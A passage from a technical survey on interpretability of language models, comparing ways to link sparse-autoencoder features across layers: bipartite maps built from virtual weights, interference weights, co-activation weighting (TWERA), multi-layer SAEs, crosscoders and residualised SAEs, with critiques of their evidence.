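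Each feature therefore sits at the weighted average position of the features it links to, stretched by 1/σ. The table extends the example of the perpendicular features to three dimensions, adding an earlier feature A3 and a later feature B2 that mostly reads it:

| Feature | Direction it writes or reads | Position on the map's axis |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (earlier) | Writes (1, 0, 0) | 0.85 |
| A2 (earlier) | Writes (0, 1, 0) | 0.85 |
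| A3 (earlier) | Writes (0, 0, 1) | −1.39 |
| B1 (later) | Reads (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1.00 |
| B2 (later) | Reads (0.1, 0.1, 0.99) | −1.19 |

The decoder directions of the three earlier features, A1, A2 and A3, are perpendicular to each other, so they give no basis for placing A1 closer to A2 than to A3 on a decoder map. The bipartite map puts A1 and A2 at the same point, near the feature that reads them both.

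Averaging also places a later feature that reads equally from two distant groups halfway between them, perhaps beside an earlier feature that it doesn't read at all. This can happen even without the distortions of a flat map, so when an earlier and a later feature appear close together, their entry in M needs to be checked.

### How many links to keep

Two dictionaries of 16,384 features each have 268 million virtual weights between them, and nearly all are non-zero. Keeping every positive weight would make the real links hard to find among the chance ones. If all the vectors had length 1 and pointed in random directions in 2,304 dimensions, each later feature would have about 8,200 positive links, with weights adding up to about 136. Ten real links of 0.7 each would make up only 5% of such a feature's total. A cutoff of 0.1 would remove nearly all the chance links, leaving about 200 among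 the 268 million pairs.

But a strict cutoff breaks the graph into pieces, and each piece adds another singular value of 1, the largest possible. A hundred isolated pairs of features could therefore take up the first hundred axes, so the map should cover only the largest connected piece, or one piece at a time. Correspondence analysis also tends to bend a single gradient into an arch, as ecologists have found, so a curve on this map is weak evidence of a feature manifold.

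For two dictionaries, the 268 million weights take up about one gigabyte at four bytes each, so storage isn't a serious problem. A researcher can also compute M in blocks and keep only, say, the 20 strongest links into each later feature, which leaves about 330,000 links. The computation needed to find the singular vectors is roughly proportional to the number of links.

Linking features across a whole model is much harder. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses one Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 features after each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Those dictionaries form 325 pairs, with 87 billion virtual weights in total, which take up about 350 gigabytes.

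### A construction without a published test

The bipartite map combines standard methods, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on SAE dictionaries. The closest work is by Winnicki and colleagues, who also link source features to target features, but through a transcoder. For each transcoder feature, they list the SAE features it tends to read from and write towards, then derive links between SAE features from these lists. They use these links for search and browsing.

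Most published graphs of SAE features instead link features that fire together within a single dictionary. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), for example, keeps the top 1% of feature pairs by normalised mutual information and finds 814 clusters with the Leiden algorithm. Such a graph can group two features that respond to the same topic even if no later feature reads both.

A reasonable null model for the bipartite map would apply one random rotation to all the later encoder directions. This preserves the angles within each dictionary but destroys any correspondence between what the earlier features write and what the later ones read. If the rotated version produced equally clear groups, the original groups would not be evidence of such a correspondence. If it didn't, the groups could still reflect a few broad directions common to both dictionaries, so a researcher would also need to remove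 earlier features and check whether the activations of later features in the same group change.

### Large weights that do nothing

Interference is the most serious objection to reading M directly. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them because the model packs many directions into a limited space, even if the link serves no purpose.

The pentagon from the first section shows how this happens. A network that only has to copy five features needs five links, one from each feature to its own output. But when the features share two dimensions, the matrix of virtual weights has 25 non-zero entries. Five are the intended links, and of the other 20, ten are 0.31 and ten are −0.81. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these unintended entries interference weights.

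One toy model, which compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, was trained twice with different seeds. The useful weights were positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Retraining only the SAEs on a real model wouldn't provide the same check, because the interference comes from the model. In a more complex toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

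Training does little to remove overlaps between features that never fire together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) shows that in a single SAE whose encoder is a copy of its decoder, training pushes features towards right angles only if they are active at the same time. The same plausibly applies across layers, since a link from an earlier feature to a later one does no harm if the earlier feature is inactive whenever the later one could fire.

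In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found signs of interference in an 18-layer language model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the outputs of several later MLPs. One feature was for saying the name of a game, and many of its strongest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear connection to games. They then sampled 1,000 features and checked their links on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share joined features that never fired together. They call this evidence suggestive because some of those pairs might fire together in a larger sample.

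*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives clearer evidence. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, and expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse. Because the weight links two tokens directly, a badly learned feature can't explain it.

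Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness (how much it changes the model's output) and helpfulness (how much the prediction loss rises when they remove it). They found helpful and harmful weights at every size. But for a feature that fires on Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to sensible outputs, so size isn't always misleading.

Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing weights by size raised it much more, so the map's first step, which keeps the largest positive weights, is a poor filter by itself. Nearly half of a random sample of 7,765 weights helped at least slightly on average, and Turner and colleagues conclude that even a perfect filter would leave tens of millions of weights to interpret. They suspect that the solution is better features.

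### Negative links, attention and normalisation

The map also leaves out inhibitory links, because spectral co-clustering needs non-negative weights. This is partly because the method divides by the square roots of row and column totals, which could be zero or negative if weights were negative. Using absolute values would avoid this problem but place a feature next to the features that inhibit it. A separate map of the negative links would be safer.

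Another feature in the one-layer transformer fires on newlines in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but these are almost uninformative because input through the attention heads nearly cancels them. Its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens and stop it from firing on those tokens. A map based only on positive weights would place this feature among the positions and omit its links to the whitespace tokens.

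Attention also carries information between tokens, whereas M covers only what stays at the same token. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally" by attending back to the first mention. M has no entry for this route. Even their more detailed graphs, which trace information through the attention heads on a single prompt, show only that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, not why the model attended to it.

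One could compute an extra matrix for each attention head by passing the earlier decoder vectors through the head's linear map before taking the dot product. In related work, Liu and Deng project a feature's decoder vector into the next attention layer. But a per-head matrix doesn't show when the head attends to the relevant token. Information can also pass through several heads in turn, and *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the number of possible routes grows combinatorially.

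If the later dictionary reads from the residual stream after normalisation, the strength of a link also varies between tokens, because normalisation scales the same contribution down more when the residual stream vector has a larger norm. The virtual weights then give the relative strength of a later feature's inputs on a single token, but not a fixed effect across tokens.

### Weighting links by how features fire together

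To reduce interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of co-activation. Their target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is

TWERAⱼᵢ = Mⱼᵢ × E[fᵢfⱼ] / E[fⱼ]

where E means the average over many tokens. The fraction is the average strength of the earlier feature, giving more weight to tokens on which the later feature fires strongly. A simpler version, expected residual attribution, counts every token on which the later feature fires equally. The table shows how TWERA could rank three inputs to one later feature:

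| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average strength | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.30 | 4 | 1.2 |
| R | 0.05 | 20 | 1.0 |

P has the largest virtual weight but never fires with the later feature, so TWERA removes it. For the game-name feature, this kind of reordering filtered out many unrelated features and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

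TWERA can rank weak links too highly. R's virtual weight is small enough to be a product of chance, yet R ranks almost as high as Q because it fires strongly whenever the later feature does. Ameisen and colleagues found many such links and say that TWERA relies heavily on co-activation. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If an earlier feature always stops a later one from firing, the two never fire together and their link gets a TWERA of 0.

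TWERA could replace the raw weights in the first step of the bipartite map. The new map would partly reflect which features fire together, so a researcher should compare it with a map made from co-activation alone. Groups that appear on both maps could be explained without virtual weights.

Restricting the features to a narrow task is another way to reduce interference. Ameisen and colleagues examined the raw virtual weights between 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition in the 18-layer model. Most of the links made sense. For example, features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 pushed the model towards answers ending in 5. This graph has at most 8.6 million links. It would be a good first test for the bipartite map because the correct groups are largely known.

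### Telling similar features apart by what reads them

In preliminary results published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) tested whether a feature's readers help to predict its effect on behaviour. They started with two cross-layer transcoder features that both fire on the word "green", respond to similar passages and directly promote similar output tokens. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

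By TWERA, the feature that changed the answer had its strongest later connections to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one for saying "green". The other feature connected mostly to features for hex codes, the strings that specify colours on web pages, so Goel and colleagues predicted that it would matter for a question about the hex value of green. Suppressing it on that question changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

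They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates by how likely they were to be that feature, using different information each time. The score is the normalised rank of the correct feature,

(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5:

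| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Passages and the output tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages and its strongest later features by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Adding the later features to the passages improved the score from 0.457 to 0.381, which moves the correct feature's average rank in a group of four from 2.37 to 2.14. Goel and colleagues call the improvement modest.

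Ten groups is also a very small sample. Opus ranked each group several times with the candidates in different orders, which reduces the effect of order but adds no new groups. If scores vary between groups about as much as they would for random rankings, an average over ten groups has a standard error of about 0.12, which is larger than the improvement of 0.076. Using the same groups in every condition makes the comparison more precise, but the result could still easily change with another ten groups.

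The experiment also doesn't show that the virtual weights caused the improvement. TWERA combines them with co-activation, so a list of later features that often fire with the given feature might have helped Opus just as much. Giving Opus a list chosen by co-activation alone would test this. The successful prediction about hex codes is more persuasive than the average scores, because Goel and colleagues used the connections to work out what kind of question would reveal the second feature's effect. But it is a single example, and it supports inspecting the features that read a given feature, not placing all features on a map.

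## Training one dictionary on several layers

Training a single dictionary on several layers avoids the need to match features between layers, because each feature number refers to the same feature at every layer. The choice of architecture determines in advance what counts as the same feature. A feature in a multi-layer SAE keeps the same direction at every layer but may fire at only some of them, whereas a feature in a crosscoder has one activation for all layers but its direction may change between them.

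### One direction for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained each TopK SAE on the residual stream at every layer of a model, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. Over the first five layers of Pythia 70M, the multi-layer SAE left 7 to 14% of the variance unexplained, about the same as SAEs trained on each layer alone. An SAE trained only on the first layer left 38% unexplained at the second layer and 68% at the fifth.

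Because the residual stream carries vectors forward, the team expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they treated each feature's activity as a distribution over layers and measured its variance, first over many tokens and then on single tokens. For example, a feature in a 12-layer model might fire only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half. Its variance would be zero on any single token but 9 over all tokens, which is about 75% of the variance of activity spread evenly over the 12 layers.

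Real features behaved much like this one. Over 10 million tokens, the variance for one feature averaged 54 to 88% of the total for all features, depending on the model. The variance on a single token was only about 1 to 10% of that feature's variance over the whole sample. A feature is therefore often active at several layers over many tokens, but usually at one layer for any given token. The variance over the whole sample broadly increased with model size, which fits Lawson and colleagues' finding that activations at adjacent layers are more alike in larger models.

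A wide spread doesn't prove that a feature has one meaning throughout the model. A direction that responded to unrelated things at different layers would also have a high percentage. The short duration on single tokens may partly come from TopK, which kept 32 features per activation, so a feature can drop out when others outrank it even if its concept is still present.

Features might also switch off because their concepts change direction between layers. The team tested this with the tuned lens, which uses learned affine maps (linear maps plus an offset) to translate each layer's activations into the coordinates of the last layer. They expected features to span more layers, but over many tokens the percentage fell to between 37 and 41%. The single-token percentage rose, partly because its denominator is the variance that had fallen.

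If a concept's direction rotates between layers, a multi-layer SAE needs a second feature to represent it at later layers. Lawson and colleagues looked for such duplicates among pairs of features with high decoder cosines and found few. But this search misses duplicates that point in very different directions. If a concept's direction rotated by 80 degrees, its two features would have a cosine of only 0.17, and researchers would have to match them another way.

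### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, let the direction change. A crosscoder reads the activations aˡ from all layers at once and computes a single list of feature activations:

f(x) = ReLU(Σₗ Wˡ_enc aˡ(x) + b_enc)

Each layer then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that layer from the shared list:

âˡ(x) = Wˡ_dec f(x) + bˡ_dec

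If dᵢˡ is the decoder vector of feature i at layer l, the loss is

L = Σₗ ‖aˡ − âˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖dᵢˡ‖

The penalty adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors over the layers. An alternative is to join these vectors into one long vector and penalise its length. Suppose a feature's decoder vector has length 1 at one layer, and training could add a vector of length 0.1 at another. The sum would rise by 0.1, but the length of the long vector would rise by only 0.005. The alternative therefore does little to discourage features from spreading over layers, while the sum pushes small contributions to zero. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, partly because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs.

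Plotting the length ‖dᵢˡ‖ against the layer l shows where feature i is present, and the cosine between dᵢˡ and dᵢᵐ shows how much its direction changes between layers l and m. In an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often so gradually that they had substantial length at most layers. Their directions were much more stable than chance but still drifted considerably, even between layers where the feature stayed strong. Some features persisted through the whole model while their direction changed rapidly, which is direct evidence against tracking a concept across many layers by decoder cosine alone.

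MLPs may cause some of the turning in feature directions. The team trained another crosscoder that took the residual stream before an MLP as input and reconstructed both that input and the MLP's output. For features present in both, the input and output directions were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was low and varied widely, so the MLP seems to output many features in a different direction from the one they had in its input.

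*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to 32 snapshots of one layer, saved while Pythia models were training. It uses linear probes to check that decoder length tracks a feature's strength. Most features turned sharply around training step 1,000, to directions nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones, and then rotated more slowly.

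A gradual rise in a feature's decoder length across layers is hard to interpret because it has several possible causes. Lindsey and colleagues note that several layers might build the feature together, or that one layer might create it and the next amplify it. The crosscoder's architecture allows a third explanation. Suppose a concept appears abruptly at layer 4 on half of its tokens and at layer 10 on the rest. The crosscoder gives the feature one activation per token and one fixed decoder vector per layer, so its best compromise for layers 4 to 9 is a vector of half the full length. In the plot, the feature would then seem to form in two stages, even though the concept appears all at once on each token.

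Crosscoders also make it easier to draw comparable maps of different layers. Aligned UMAP needs a list of which points correspond across the maps, and a crosscoder provides one because each feature has the same index at every layer. A layer's map should leave out features whose decoder vectors have almost no length at that layer, since the directions of those vectors are mostly noise.

### Group crosscoders

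A crosscoder can also be trained on activations from a single layer. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) does this with rotated and mirrored versions of the same image. The activations come from mixed3b, a layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 whose neurons earlier researchers had sorted into families such as curve detectors. The crosscoder reads the activation for the original image and predicts the activations for all 32 versions (16 rotations, each with and without a reflection). Each feature's decoder vector therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version.

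Rotating a feature amounts to rearranging its blocks. Gorton measures the similarity of features i and j as

Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g(dⱼ))

where g runs over the 32 rearrangements. Two curve detectors that differ only in orientation get a similarity of 1. Comparing the blocks within one feature also reveals its own symmetry. A line detector's blocks repeat after half a turn, while a curve detector's repeat only after a full turn.

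Gorton drew the map by running UMAP twice. The first run used distances based on S and produced four dimensions, and the second reduced those to two using cosine distance. The features formed distinct clusters that largely matched the known families. One cluster, for divots and corners, ran from angular shapes to curved ones. The boundaries between families were much less clear on a map of an ordinary SAE for the same layer, which was also made by running UMAP twice.

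That comparison changes both the training and the distance measure, because the SAE map used plain cosine distance in both runs. Curve detectors at different orientations might have formed a tighter cluster mainly because S ignores orientation. Mapping the group crosscoder's features with plain cosine distance would show how much the training contributed. The comparison is also visual, and UMAP tends to exaggerate gaps. A null model should use S as well, since the largest of 32 cosines averages about two standard deviations above zero by chance.

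### Subtracting what the earlier layer predicts

Residualised SAEs keep a separate dictionary for each layer but try to stop them from learning the same things. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fit an affine map from one selected layer to the next and train the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict:

r = h_later − (A h_earlier + c)

The method reconstructs the later activation by passing the earlier reconstruction through the map and adding the SAE's output. If a concept's direction only rotates between the layers, the map's matrix A can account for the rotation, and the later dictionary doesn't need a feature for that concept. For an earlier feature with decoder direction d, the vector Ad is a prediction of its direction at the later layer.

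They tested the method on four layers of Pythia 1.4B and on several sets of layers in Gemma 2 9B, with 65,536 features per dictionary. In Pythia, with 80 active features, each decoder direction's highest cosine similarity with another averaged 0.189 in the residualised SAEs, compared with 0.222 in ordinary SAEs. Random directions would average about 0.1, so the reduction is moderate. The residualised SAEs explained less of the variance in activations (78 to 86%, compared with 82 to 90%).

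Despite this, replacing several layers of Gemma at once raised prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with the shared dictionaries, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs. In Pythia, the shared dictionaries did better only with 160 or more active features. They were also better at detecting concepts from a few features, but usually worse at removing a misleading cue without harming the main task.

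The subtraction removes whatever is linearly predictable from the earlier activation, which isn't always what the model carried forward. If an MLP computes something new that correlates with that activation, the affine map may remove part of it. Poduval and colleagues recognise that a stronger predictor could discard useful information, but they don't settle how strong it should be.

### When the loss decides what looks shared

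The best evidence of artefacts in shared training comes from crosscoders that compare two models instead of two layers. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained such crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Earlier work had classified a feature as chat-only if its decoder vector for the base model had almost no length. Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can produce such features even though the base model also represents the concept.

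The first, which they call complete shrinkage, is easiest to see with one concept. If the concept adds a vector of length c to a model's activation, the loss is lowest when the feature adds a vector of length c − λ/2, or nothing if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 6, lengths of 5 in the chat model and 3 in the base model shrink to 2 and 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at 60% of the chat model's strength.

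The second, latent decoupling, arises because the loss is the same whether or not the two models share a feature. One shared feature adds a sparsity penalty of fᵢ(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). If the crosscoder instead learns a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that always fire together, the penalty is fᵢ‖d_base‖ + fᵢ‖d_chat‖, which is equal, and the reconstruction is identical. The team found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1. Sharing is better only because the dictionary's size is limited.

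To detect both problems, they rescaled each chat-only feature's direction to fit the base model's activations as well as possible. If the rescaled direction explained part of the base model's reconstruction error, shrinkage had probably occurred. If it explained much of the reconstruction itself, other features represented the same concept. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder failed at least one of these tests.

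They propose replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which puts no direct pressure on decoder lengths and discourages duplicates, because each one uses up a place among the active features. Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed both tests. However, BatchTopK's selection rule may favour features shared by both models. It ranks features by activation times total decoder length, so a feature that adds 1 to each model's reconstruction outranks one that adds 1.5 to a single model's, even though the second can remove more squared error (2.25 against 2).

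These results also cast doubt on some earlier findings. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found three clear groups of features: base-only, shared and fine-tuned-only. They found three similar groups when they compared activations before and after an MLP. Both experiments used the L1 penalty, and Minder and colleagues attribute the clean separation in their own L1 crosscoder to the loss. Most of the model-specific features in Claude were hard to interpret. In a follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that such features tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things.

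The same penalty can split a concept between layers, since the loss has the same form. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders mostly learn features tied to particular layers, many of which detect surface patterns such as digits. It proposes building each feature's weights at different layers from a small set of shared patterns, and randomly hiding layers during training, which penalises features that depend on a single layer. Across four models, these changes improved the F1 score for detecting concepts by 10 to 30 points and cut reconstruction error by 25 to 50%. The modified crosscoders also detected concepts better than separate SAEs, which had outperformed standard crosscoders.

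Hiding layers rewards features for spreading across layers, so the new features' wider spread isn't evidence that the model's concepts span more layers. The gains in detection and reconstruction are better evidence that the changes help, because neither score directly rewards spreading.

### Cost and flexibility

Training a crosscoder with 100,000 features on 18 layers takes about as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 100,000 features each, which provide 1.8 million features. With the same total number of features, Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder had a much lower loss than separate SAEs, but at large budgets it needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss. Limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers saved compute but increased the loss roughly in proportion.

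The crosscoder had a much larger advantage in how few active features it needed to describe the whole model. A feature that persists through 18 layers counts once in a crosscoder and up to 18 times in separate SAEs. The lower count is a real simplification only if the feature stands for the same concept in all of those layers.

| Approach | Can a feature's direction change between layers? | Can it fire at one layer but not another? | Can it use existing dictionaries? |
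|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | No | Yes | No |
| Crosscoder | Yes | No | No |
| Residualised SAEs | Yes, through the affine map | Yes | No |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Matching separately trained dictionaries afterwards is more flexible, because researchers can use public dictionaries such as Gemma Scope, add a layer without retraining the others, and compare matches from SAE Match, optimal transport and co-activation. With shared training, changing the definition of a match means training again. The main advantage of shared training is that differences between separate training runs can't hide a correspondence between layers. But two crosscoders trained from different seeds would still need matching to each other, and no evidence suggests that their features would avoid the instability of ordinary SAEs.

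A researcher can combine the approaches by training an ordinary SAE at one layer and matching its features to the crosscoder's decoder directions there. Lindsey and colleagues say, based on informal inspection, that crosscoder features that peak at a layer look similar to those of an SAE trained on that layer. If a crosscoder feature has substantial length at two layers, and separate SAEs at both layers have close counterparts that fire on the same tokens, the link is unlikely to be an artifact of the shared loss.
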